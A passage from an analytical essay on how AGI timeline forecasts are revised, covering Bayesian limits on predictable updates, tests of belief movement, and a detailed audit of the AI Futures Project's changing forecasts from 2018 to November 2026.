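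Schwarz could check his feeling with the same arithmetic. Suppose he gives AGI by 2030 a 25% chance and is 80% sure that he will soon be at 30%. For the overall average to be 25%, his probability in the other 20% of cases must average 5%. If he can describe news that would lower his probability to 5%, he can stay at 25%. If the worst news he can imagine would leave him at 20%, his average is 28%, and he should move to 28% now. But his chart shows medians, and a foreseeable change in a median may need no correction.

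Carlsmith was writing about the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, not about dates, and he used his own mistake as one example. In 2021 he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if it did exist. But he expected to be much more worried than that once he encountered such a system. He had not included this foreseeable revision in his 5% estimate, which he soon more than doubled.

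He thinks people make this mistake because they believe in future AI only abstractly. New models often surprised him at a gut level even when they were about as good as he had predicted. This can also distort a timeline. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance, but knows she would raise that to 40% if she saw an AI complete a month-long project by itself. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of seeing that next year, her probability today should be at least 20%.

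The limit on how far a single result can raise a probability also applies to all future results combined. According to Carlsmith, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in $x$ chance that their probability will ever multiply by $x$, so someone at 5% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. The same reasoning limits how likely a fall can be, because a fall in the probability that AGI will arrive is a rise in the probability that it won't.

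Under these limits, a reversal can be ordinary. Greenblatt went from 25% to 15% and then, for the same milestone, back to about 26%. A forecaster at 25% can have up to an 88% chance of falling to 15% or below (0.75 / 0.85), and from there up to a 58% chance of rising to 26% or above (0.15 / 0.26). A perfect Bayesian could therefore make a reversal at least this large up to about half the time. Many repeated reversals are much less likely. One of Carlsmith's readers calculated that a Bayesian has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times.

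A long run of revisions in one direction isn't proof of an error either. The no-drift rule is about what a forecaster herself expects, and the world may not behave as she expects. Another reader cited research by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets, where forecasts of interest rates seem to move predictably. Rational people can revise this way when they are learning about something that changes slowly, because an early misjudgement takes years to correct. In hindsight their revisions all go in the same direction, but they couldn't have known that in advance.

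The rule is also a poor reason to defend an old number. If someone gave AGI a 1% chance without much thought and now thinks 20% is right, the limit on increases implies that she had at most a 5% chance of making such a change. The most likely explanation is that the 1% was wrong when she gave it. Carlsmith advises people in this position to say "oops" and change their estimate. He would rather people made foreseeable revisions in advance. One reader tried to do so in *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, which sets out forecasts for the following year or so and how the writer should revise if they turn out to be wrong.

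### Waiting and the receding date

One kind of evidence arrives every day, which is that AGI hasn't. What this implies depends on the hazard rate, the chance that the milestone arrives in the next short period, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If the hazard rate is a constant $h$ per year, the chance of arrival within $t$ years is

$$P(T\le t)=1-e^{-ht}$$

and the median wait is $\ln 2/h$. At 7% a year this comes to 9.9 years. The formula is the same whenever the forecaster starts counting, so after five years without AGI her median is still 9.9 years away:

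| | Start of 2027 | Start of 2032, if AGI hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI in the next ten years | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | 50% | 30% |
| Median | late 2036 | late 2041 |

This forecaster has moved her median by five years without changing her mind about anything. People often mock forecasters for revisions like this, which leave a technology always ten years away, but hers follows the no-drift rule. In 2027 she thought there was a 30% chance that AGI would arrive by 2032, which would raise her probability of AGI by the end of 2036 to 100%, and a 70% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower that probability to 30%. The weighted average is about 50%.

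A forecaster can't keep saying AGI is ten years away indefinitely, though. With a hazard rate of 7% a year, the chance of seeing no AGI for 30 years is only 12%. At 2% it would be 55%. Thirty years without AGI therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 4.5, and a forecaster who has said "ten years" throughout needs other evidence to keep the higher rate.

Real forecasters don't know the hazard rate, so waiting should push their predicted dates back by more than the time that has passed. Take someone who thinks the rate is equally likely to be 20% or 2% a year. The chance of AGI within ten years is 86% at the fast rate and 18% at the slow one, so she says 52%. Five years then pass without AGI. The chance of that was 37% at the fast rate and 90% at the slow one, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 in favour of the slow rate. She now gives the fast rate a 29% chance, and her probability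 of AGI in the next ten years falls to 38%. Her median goes from 9 years away to 18, so if she started in 2027, her median date has moved from 2036 to 2050.

More generally, suppose a forecaster gave probability $p$ to AGI arriving by some future date and $q$ to it arriving by now. If it hasn't arrived, that alone lowers her probability for the later date to $(p-q)/(1-q)$. All recorded timelines come from a history without AGI, so they should tend to lengthen. The record is missing the balancing cases, in which AGI arrives and everyone's probability jumps to 100%.

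Waiting alone should lengthen timelines only slightly for anyone who thought immediate arrival was very unlikely. Suppose Greenblatt had given full automation of AI research a 2% chance of arriving in the first eight months of 2025. When it didn't arrive, his 25% would have fallen to 23.5%, but he lowered it to 15%. Waiting also probably explains only part of the two years that Metaculus forecasters added to their timelines in the year to February 2026. The forecaster with two possible rates would have added more than two years to her median in her first year of waiting, but only because she had given AGI a 10% chance of arriving that year.

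Progress on indicators can easily outweigh the evidence from AGI not arriving. For the same forecaster, one year without AGI favours the slow rate by a factor of 1.2, so a single piece of good news that favours the fast rate by the same factor cancels it. If five years of benchmark scores, revenue and other indicators favour the fast rate by a factor of 6 in total, her probability of AGI in the next ten years rises from 52% to 67%, even though AGI did not arrive in those five years.

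The passage of time can even shorten a timeline by itself, if the forecaster thought a slowdown would have shown signs by now and none have appeared. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. You should therefore expect to become more worried about dying, even though you will probably survive.

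Similarly, a forecaster might think AI will probably stall before it reaches AGI. Each year without a stall makes AGI more likely, even though she still expects AI to stall eventually. A year with neither a visible stall nor AGI can shorten or lengthen her timeline, depending on which she had thought more likely that year and how much each would have changed her estimate.

### Testing a record of revisions

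Under the no-drift rule, a forecaster who keeps changing her mind should also be learning something. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turned this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. To use it, we don't need to know what news a forecaster received or what she should have made of it. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. Uncertainty is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If $p_0$ is her probability now and $p_1$ is her probability later, the no-drift rule, $E[p_1]=p_0$, gives

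$$E[(p_1-p_0)^2]=E[p_1^2]-p_0^2=p_0(1-p_0)-E[p_1(1-p_1)]$$

Expected movement therefore equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Both are 0.0135 for the forecaster who will go from 25% to either 40% or 16%. Her expected movement is 0.375 × 0.15² + 0.625 × 0.09², and her uncertainty will fall from 0.1875 to an average of 0.174.

Greenblatt's three published figures, 25%, 15% and about 29%, give a movement of 0.10² + 0.14², or 0.030. His uncertainty rose from 0.188 to 0.206, so the reduction in uncertainty was −0.018. If the 29% is replaced with the 26% he gave for the original milestone, the movement is 0.022 and the reduction is −0.005, so a good part of the mismatch between movement and reduction comes from the change of milestone.

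Neither pair of figures counts against him, because movement and uncertainty reduction have to match only on average. If the invented forecaster gets her strong result and goes from 25% to 40%, her movement is 0.0225 and her uncertainty rises by 0.0525. That is a bigger mismatch than Greenblatt's, although she has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement would make a single series of revisions suspicious. By their formula, a Bayesian who starts at 25% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above about 2.35. Greenblatt would have to make around 160 revisions of the size he has made so far to reach that. Augenblick and Rabin believe the true threshold is lower, but he would still need dozens of revisions to reach it. No single series can show that someone moves too little, because a Bayesian's probability can change a lot through many tiny revisions.

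With many series, the chance differences average out. If movement still exceeds uncertainty reduction, the forecasters are probably overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew. If it falls short, they may be underreacting or clinging to their first opinion. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take about a hundred series like Greenblatt's.

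But a hundred AGI forecasters might not be enough, because the statistics require independent series of forecasts, and these people all respond to the same news. If they all lengthened their timelines after GPT-5 and shortened them after Opus 4.6, they would provide little more evidence than one person.

The result is also biased because AGI has not arrived. Suppose a forecaster goes from 25% to 15% in ten one-point steps, just because time passes without AGI. Her movement is 0.001 and her uncertainty falls by 0.06, so she seems to be moving far too little. She would make up the difference with a large upward jump, but only if AGI arrives. For probabilities below 50%, the test will therefore tend to show too little movement even among perfect Bayesians, and a finding of too much movement would be more convincing.

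Nobody can run the test on a series of mean or median dates alone, either. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however volatile, could be quite normal for some Bayesian. A probability has a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but a mean date that moves from 2035 to 2050 and back could be a large change or a small one, depending on how spread out the forecaster's distribution is. If she also published the variance of her distribution each time, her mean dates would become testable, because their expected movement equals the expected reduction in that variance.

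On questions that do resolve, people often revise their forecasts too much. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin tested over three thousand forecasters on nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement was close to uncertainty reduction after rapid changes that looked like trading noise were removed. Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make?*, applied the test to a nationally representative survey of wage expectations and found that average movement was more than five times the average reduction in uncertainty. They thought measurement error alone was unlikely to explain the gap.

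### How much good forecasters revise

The best evidence on the size of revisions comes from a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (*Small steps to accuracy*, 2020) analysed 515 participants who worked alone on 481 geopolitical questions and could revise their forecasts at any time. The median question stayed open for 81 days. To avoid finding patterns by chance, the researchers measured participants' revision habits on half the questions and their accuracy on the other half.

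The Brier score measures accuracy using the squared error of a probability, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. An untrained forecaster with average habits scored about 0.36. Someone whose typical revision was 10 percentage points would score 0.33, and someone whose typical revision was 31 points would score 0.39. The frequency of revisions mattered about as much. People who made small, frequent revisions averaged 0.29, compared with 0.43 for people who made large, rare ones. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate.

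Small revisers did well mostly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, so their success doesn't show that forecasters should shrink their revisions. Frequent revisers started no better than others and improved over time. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Shrinking all the revisions by up to 30% worsened scores by up to 4%, and enlarging them by 20–30% improved scores by 0.3%. So the forecasters had, if anything, reacted slightly too little.

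That seems to contradict the 20% excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found, and Atanasov and colleagues also found excess movement in their own data. Both findings can be true if people partly forget their earlier evidence when new evidence arrives. They then move back and forth a lot but end up less confident than they should be. Augenblick and Rabin show that neglecting one's prior produces this combination.

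Whether people revise too much or too little also depends on the strength of the evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 people a card drawn from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was to have come from each. The researchers had chosen the mix of suits, so they knew the correct probabilities. Participants nearly always revised in the right direction, but they treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and strong evidence as weaker than it was.

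In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the answers. If $S$ is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people act on average as if it were $0.88\,S^{0.76}$. Converted back into likelihood ratios, this gives:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 1.2 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 5.3 |

The small errors in the first two rows accumulate. Ten independent pieces of news with a ratio of 1.05 each should take a forecaster from 25% to 35%. If she reacts to each one separately as the formula predicts, she ends up at 45%. Someone who revises after every model release is more likely to overreact in this way than someone who waits and considers a year's releases together. A single result with a ratio of 10 should take her from 25% to 77%, but she would stop at 64%.

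The pattern also appears outside card experiments. Basketball fans who followed a hypothetical game overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth. Augenblick and colleagues found too much movement in betting markets and S&P 500 options when the outcome was far off, which is when news is usually weak, and too little when it was near. For the options, the change came about two weeks before expiry.

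Forecasts of AGI timelines are far from being resolved, and most news about them is weak evidence, so these results give some reason to suspect that forecasters overreact to each new model. But Augenblick and colleagues' explanation assumes that people know which way the evidence points and are unsure only of its strength. With AGI, people often dispute the direction too. No one knows the true likelihood ratio of a benchmark score either, so we can't tell whether a particular forecaster has overreacted to it.

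The tournament results carry over imperfectly for a different reason. Participants could see their scores and rankings throughout each season and learn from them how far to trust their first impressions, but nobody has ever had a score for an AGI forecast. A forecaster who changes her AGI forecast by only a point or two at a time may have made an excellent first estimate or may be stubborn, and her record of revisions will look the same either way. Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply where large, sudden shifts are common, as in drug trials. If AI progress can speed up abruptly, a good AGI forecaster may need to make some large revisions.

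People's revision habits do seem to carry over from one question to another, though. In the tournament, the size of a person's revisions on half of the questions correlated at 0.79 with their size on the other half, and the frequency of revisions correlated at 0.98. So one could check whether an AGI forecaster's revisions improved her accuracy on short-term questions that have resolved, such as benchmark scores or company revenue. If she regularly revises too far on those questions, she probably does so on AGI too, and others can discount her latest revision.

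## One project's record of its own revisions

A forecaster's revisions are easier to judge if she records the reasons for them as well as their size. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have done this more fully than most AGI forecasters, and new data about AI explains only some of their revisions. They also revised their forecasts because METR changed its measurements, they changed some of the guesses they used as inputs to their model, critics found mistakes in the model itself, other forecasters persuaded them, and the question they were answering changed.

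A median can move because of new data, a corrected error, or a change in the question, and someone who sees only that it moved can't tell which happened. The difference matters because new data is relevant to everyone, the correction of an error is relevant mainly to people who had relied on the faulty model, and a change in the question shouldn't alter anyone's timeline.

### Medians from 2018 to 2026

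In January 2026, Lifland compiled both men's median dates for AGI (meaning TED-AI) for AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The last row of this table comes from the project's April update.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Stated reason or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070* | | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050* | | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 |
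| November 2020 | 2030* | | 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 |
| 2021 | 2029* | 2060* | Both men recalled these figures later |
| 2022 | 2027* | 2050 | Kokotajlo joined OpenAI; Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Lifland: probably faster progress than he expected |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Lifland: partly time spent with people who had shorter timelines |
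| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from the group's model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic; Lifland: the finished model |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a talk with Greenblatt; Lifland: a corrected model and METR's trial of coding tools |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in *AI 2027*; Lifland: early results from a new model |
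| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029* | Mid-2033* | Faster progress in coding than they expected |

An asterisk marks a figure that nobody stated in that form at the time. Lifland inferred some of these figures from forecasts of other events or from a single probability, and took others from later recollections. The group said its TED-AI medians had moved by a year and a half, and the April 2026 figures come from subtracting that amount.

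The early entries are shaky because a single probability, such as a 30% chance by 2040, doesn't determine the median. With a constant hazard rate, Kokotajlo's 2018 and 2020 probabilities would give medians of about 2061 and 2047, so Lifland's guesses are reasonable, but a curve with a long tail would give much later dates. The November 2020 figure also refers to a point of no return, which could come before or after AGI.

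The record doesn't fully explain every revision, as Lifland no longer remembers exactly why his median fell from 2038 to 2035 during 2024. It is also inconsistent about when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI. It quotes him saying he joined in early 2022, then gives the date as late 2022, the same time it gives for his median falling to 2027.

Some of the movement on the graph may come from rounding. When a forecaster named only a year, Lifland plotted the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's change from the end of 2029 to "around 2030" therefore appears as a six-month delay, although he may not have changed his mind.

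Even the person revising a forecast can find it hard to identify the cause. In February 2025 Kokotajlo said he had moved from 2027 to 2028 mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him. But he thought their argument had probably persuaded him because events such as disappointing returns from pretraining had already shaped his intuitions. An observer could fairly classify this revision as a response to other people's opinions or to data.

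### Corrections to the model in 2025

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets out the model that accompanied *AI 2027*. The model's two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder (AC). Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might rest on a confusion or leave out something important.

In May he changed the model in response to feedback, which lengthened his timeline moderately. The blogger titotal then published a long critique, objecting among other things that nothing in the data supported the model's assumption about how the growth of time horizons would speed up. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted some of titotal's points and paid a $500 bounty for them, but denied that the critique overturned their main conclusion. Lifland conceded that he had probably chosen parameters partly to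 suit his existing beliefs.

By July his AGI median had moved from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to the corrections to the model and to METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. He didn't say how much of the two years came from the corrections, which readers who had already taken METR's trial into account needed to know.

The group replaced the model in December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had. The group said that improvements in modelling had changed its views more than all the new evidence since April. The most important improvement was to assume a smaller speedup in AI research from AI that can't yet do all the coding. A smaller speedup delays full automation, because AI helps to build its own successors.

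The forecasters' dates changed less than their model's. Lifland went from 2030 for the superhuman coder to mid-2032 for the AC, a shift of about two years. The shift would have been a little larger if he had kept the superhuman coder, the harder milestone. He had never fully believed the old model's early dates, so he had less to revise when it turned out to be wrong. With his parameters, the new model gave late 2030 for the AC, and he added about a year and a half for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data.

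Kokotajlo felt that the AC couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly went with the model's later date because he thought his intuition was probably wrong. So the same correction mattered to him in December largely because he had decided to trust the model over himself.

### How newspapers compared a mode with a median

Kokotajlo's timeline lengthened between April 2025 and January 2026, but by less than many readers thought. The misunderstanding began with the title of *AI 2027*. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. That median had moved later by the time they published, but changing the scenario to match would have taken a lot of work. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, so the year in the title was by then roughly a mode instead of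 Kokotajlo's median.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) clarified this on the *AI 2027* website only in November 2025, when they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. That month Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress was slower than in the scenario and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took this to mean that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But a median of about 2030 gives arrival this decade close to an even chance, and it doesn't justify Marcus' flat statement that AGI isn't coming in 2027. Marcus adds that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry at having been sold a bad forecast, so at least one influential reader seems to have taken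 the title's year as a firm prediction.

In January several newspapers presented the new model's forecast as a large delay. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report of the Guardian's story, says that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. It does mention that 2027 was only their most likely date and that other team members had later ones.

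AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared an old mode with a new median, or with the model's output at median settings. The newspapers had also treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site used Lifland's parameters by default and said so. Lifland's timeline was several years longer.

Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. Comparing the 2027 in the title with the reported 2034 would have suggested a delay of seven years, most of it due to differences in statistic, milestone and person. A change of statistic alone can mislead. The invented forecaster in the first section has a mode of 2028 and a median of late 2030, so a journalist who compared the two would report a delay of more than two years although she hadn't revised her forecast.

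The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't made its old medians or its new mode very prominent. It also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's parameters first.

### Dividing up the April 2026 revision

In April Kokotajlo moved his AC median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project's summary was that coding had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than it had expected. Its detailed reasons included a switch to METR's new version of the time horizon and the addition of three new models to the data. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% success, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Both men gave a little weight to researchers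 at AI companies who kept insisting that automated research was near.

A rough calculation can divide Kokotajlo's revision between the doubling time and the requirement. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. If a work year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is 10.7 doublings away and a three-year horizon 12.3. At a steady pace, the wait is:

| | AC needs a three-year horizon | AC needs a one-year horizon |
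|---|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 5.5 months | 68 months | 59 months |
| Horizon doubles every 4 months | 49 months | 43 months |

The two changes together shorten the wait by 25 months. (Kokotajlo's median moved by only about 18 months, because his full model also includes slowing investment, AI's own contribution to research, and doublings that get easier.) The doubling time accounts for 19 of the 25 months if we change it first and 16 if we change it second, and the requirement accounts for the rest. Neither order is the correct one, so a fair method is to average the two results, which attributes about 70% of the change to the doubling time and about 30% to the requirement.

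The doubling time also changed for more than one reason. Switching to new tasks had cut METR's own estimate from about 5.4 months to 4.3. If Kokotajlo was largely following METR's figure, around half of his whole revision came from better measurement of progress that had already happened. That is a good reason to revise, but the group's summary suggests instead that AI sped up over the winter.

Kokotajlo may also have counted some of the evidence from Opus 4.6 twice. The model's score helped shorten the estimated doubling time, and its general impressiveness led him to lower the requirement, but these are partly the same evidence.

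### The uplift method

By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an AC would need or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much easier each doubling would be than the last. Lifland and colleagues therefore added two more ways to estimate the capability level at which the AC arrives, one based on company revenue and the other on coding uplift. The group came to prefer the coding uplift method.

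In the simple version of the uplift method, the time until the AC is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}$$

where $U_0$ is today's uplift, $U_{AC}$ is the uplift at which the AC arrives and $d$ is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians of 2, 20 and 5 months give 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one input at a time shows what the date depends on:

| Inputs | Doublings | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
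|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 | February 2029 |
| AC needs an uplift of 10 | 3.17 | 16 | December 2027 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

In the median case, the group's full model gives an uplift of 32 for the AC. The method's main attraction is that raising the requirement from 10 to 32 delays the AC by only nine months. Plausible time-horizon requirements differ by much larger factors.

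The doubling time is the weak point because it combines surveys, a correction and two colleagues' opinions. The group started from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group raised this doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that growth was slower.

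The two surveys also measured different things. The 1.25 was the median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 was a geometric mean. The calculation is very sensitive to the earlier figure because that figure is so close to 1. If the true uplift then had been 1.5, uplift minus one would have grown only sixfold, and the uncorrected doubling time would be 2.7 months.

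AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's staff probably exaggerate, but argues that this wouldn't change the doubling time much unless their exaggeration had increased. This holds if they overstate AI's contribution by a constant factor, since halving both 0.25 and 3 still leaves a twelvefold rise. But if they overstate uplift by a constant amount, such as 0.2 in both surveys, the corrected rise is 56-fold, and growth is even faster than the staff reported.

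One reader of the update raised a more basic problem. Uplift measures how much faster people work with AI, but the AC has to be worth more than the engineers when it works without them. Suppose AI instantly does 95% of an engineer's work and can't do the remaining 5% at all. The uplift is 20, because engineers finish their work 20 times as fast, but a company that laid them off couldn't finish any of it. The group's full model partly deals with this by including some coding tasks that are much harder than others and requiring AI to be able to do all of them. The number of hard tasks left at the end is still a guess, and the simple formula leaves them out.

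The group's dates hardly changed in August, even though it had revised several parts of its forecast. It had removed an approximation that made predictions too early, and had added the time companies need to retrain models before they benefit from better algorithms. Lifland had also raised his estimates of AI's research taste, meaning its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, after seeing preliminary results from P-Zero Research. Some of these changes push dates later and others push them earlier, so the net change can be small even when the individual changes are large.

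### Whether the three methods were independent

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because he was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue "independently" gave nearly the same date for the AC. He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they would produce. The group also tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. These precautions make deliberate tuning unlikely, but they can't remove the influence of a general view that AI will automate coding in about two years. The group acknowledged that it might have been biased without realising it.

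Forecasting revenue leaves a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expected growth to slow and used a median of five- to sevenfold growth a year. At that rate, revenue takes 14 to 17 months to grow tenfold instead of 12. The adjustment is sensible, since no company can grow tenfold a year for long, but someone with longer timelines could just as sensibly have chosen threefold.

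The three methods also share most of a model. Each helps set the capability level an AC requires, and the same equations then give the date when AI will reach it. If their assumptions about future growth in computing power or how much AI speeds up research are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

The effect on confidence is easy to calculate in an invented case. Suppose each method's date has a standard error of 18 months. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two methods, the standard error of the average is

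$$\sigma_{\text{average}}=18\sqrt{\frac{1+2\rho}{3}}$$

If three methods each give a date with a standard error of 18 months, the standard error of their average is about 10 months when the errors are independent, but 16 months when the errors have a correlation of 0.7. With independent errors, the earliest and latest dates would on average be about 30 months apart. Near-perfect agreement therefore suggests that most of the error is shared, or that each method is more accurate than the forecaster thought, and she can't tell which from the agreement alone.

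If Kokotajlo had worried that time horizons gave a badly wrong requirement for the AC, two other ways of setting it should have reassured him. They seem to justify slightly more confidence in the requirement, but not in the whole forecast. He also mentioned a fourth method, based on how fast events were following *AI 2027*, as another "interesting convergence". At his preferred pace, this method gave mid-2027, nearly a year earlier than the simple uplift model, and it relied on a scenario he had written himself. He moved his date by only a month because of it.

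A model by someone else is a better check, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes one with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, the two developments behind AI Futures Project's early dates. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development was late 2032. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a similar milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would arrive before 2029. The METR model still depends on trends in computing power and algorithms, and it was six months older than his forecast, but the two dates differed by almost four years.

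### Forecasting at full technical speed

The August update also changed the question by assuming that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The April 2025 forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic had already excluded slowdowns by governments or companies, large catastrophes, and serious supply chain disruption. The material for the later model implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed none.

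Such a change can shorten a published timeline without any news. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give TED-AI a 60% chance by 2031 if development continues at full speed, but 20% if there is a deliberate slowdown, which she thinks is 30% likely. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. If she publishes 48% in April and 60% in August, she appears to have revised sharply, although her beliefs haven't changed. The new condition made no difference for authors who had always assumed full speed, and the group didn't estimate its effect on the others.

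Forecasting this way makes sense because technical progress and political decisions call for different expertise, and people deciding whether to slow AI down need to know what will happen if they don't. But if a slowdown occurs, nobody can score the forecast. The group could also excuse a missed date by pointing to some minor pause, unless it says beforehand how large a slowdown has to be to count. In November it used a looser condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which still doesn't specify the size. It also called for the industry to pause, and if companies do, the condition will fail and we may never find out whether the forecast was right.

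### November's surprise

Lifland and colleagues revised their timelines again on 10 November, less than three months after becoming more confident. In August, Kokotajlo had given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his own median had been about 2030. In November, both thought it would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic.

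They were surprised by their estimate that AI alone had sped up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times the historical pace. The figure follows from two of METR's estimates. Scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra 0.9, and 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7.

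The chance of an AI-driven speedup that large by November was below 4% in the group's model, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which were the most bullish. An observation this improbable can justify a very large revision, but only if it is accurate. 凤凰网 reports that METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how difficult it assumed the test questions were. At 1.1, AI's share would make progress only 1.08 times as fast, which would not have been surprising.

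Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast by filtering the model's simulations, which is a way of applying Bayes' rule. The model simulates many possible futures, each with parameters drawn at random from the forecasters' distributions. They kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and in those the median arrival date of the SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later, because that meant the speedup had grown more slowly than in most of the futures they had first kept.

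Filtering works well if the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain, but here the surprise was a sign that the model itself might be wrong. The surviving futures also come from the extremes of the parameter distributions, which forecasters usually think about least. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

The project also used simpler methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027, and extending its staff's reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Most of these dates are later than February 2027, and they probably deserve more weight because they depend less on a model that had just failed. But they share a source of data, so if Anthropic is unusual or its staff are too enthusiastic, most of the dates will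 be too early. Naam, who thinks real-world progress is much slower, used little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so part of the disagreement may be about which company to look at.

The surprise also casts doubt on the correction of December 2025. The group had moved its forecast for full automation of coding years later, largely because it expected less speedup from AI before that point. By November 2026 the speedup seemed to be five months ahead of even *AI 2027*, which had assumed a larger one. The earlier model could have been right by luck, and in 2025 METR's trial had given good reason to doubt that AI was helping much. Still, a more careful model isn't always more accurate, and people who lengthened their timelines only because of the new model should check whether they still have a reason to.

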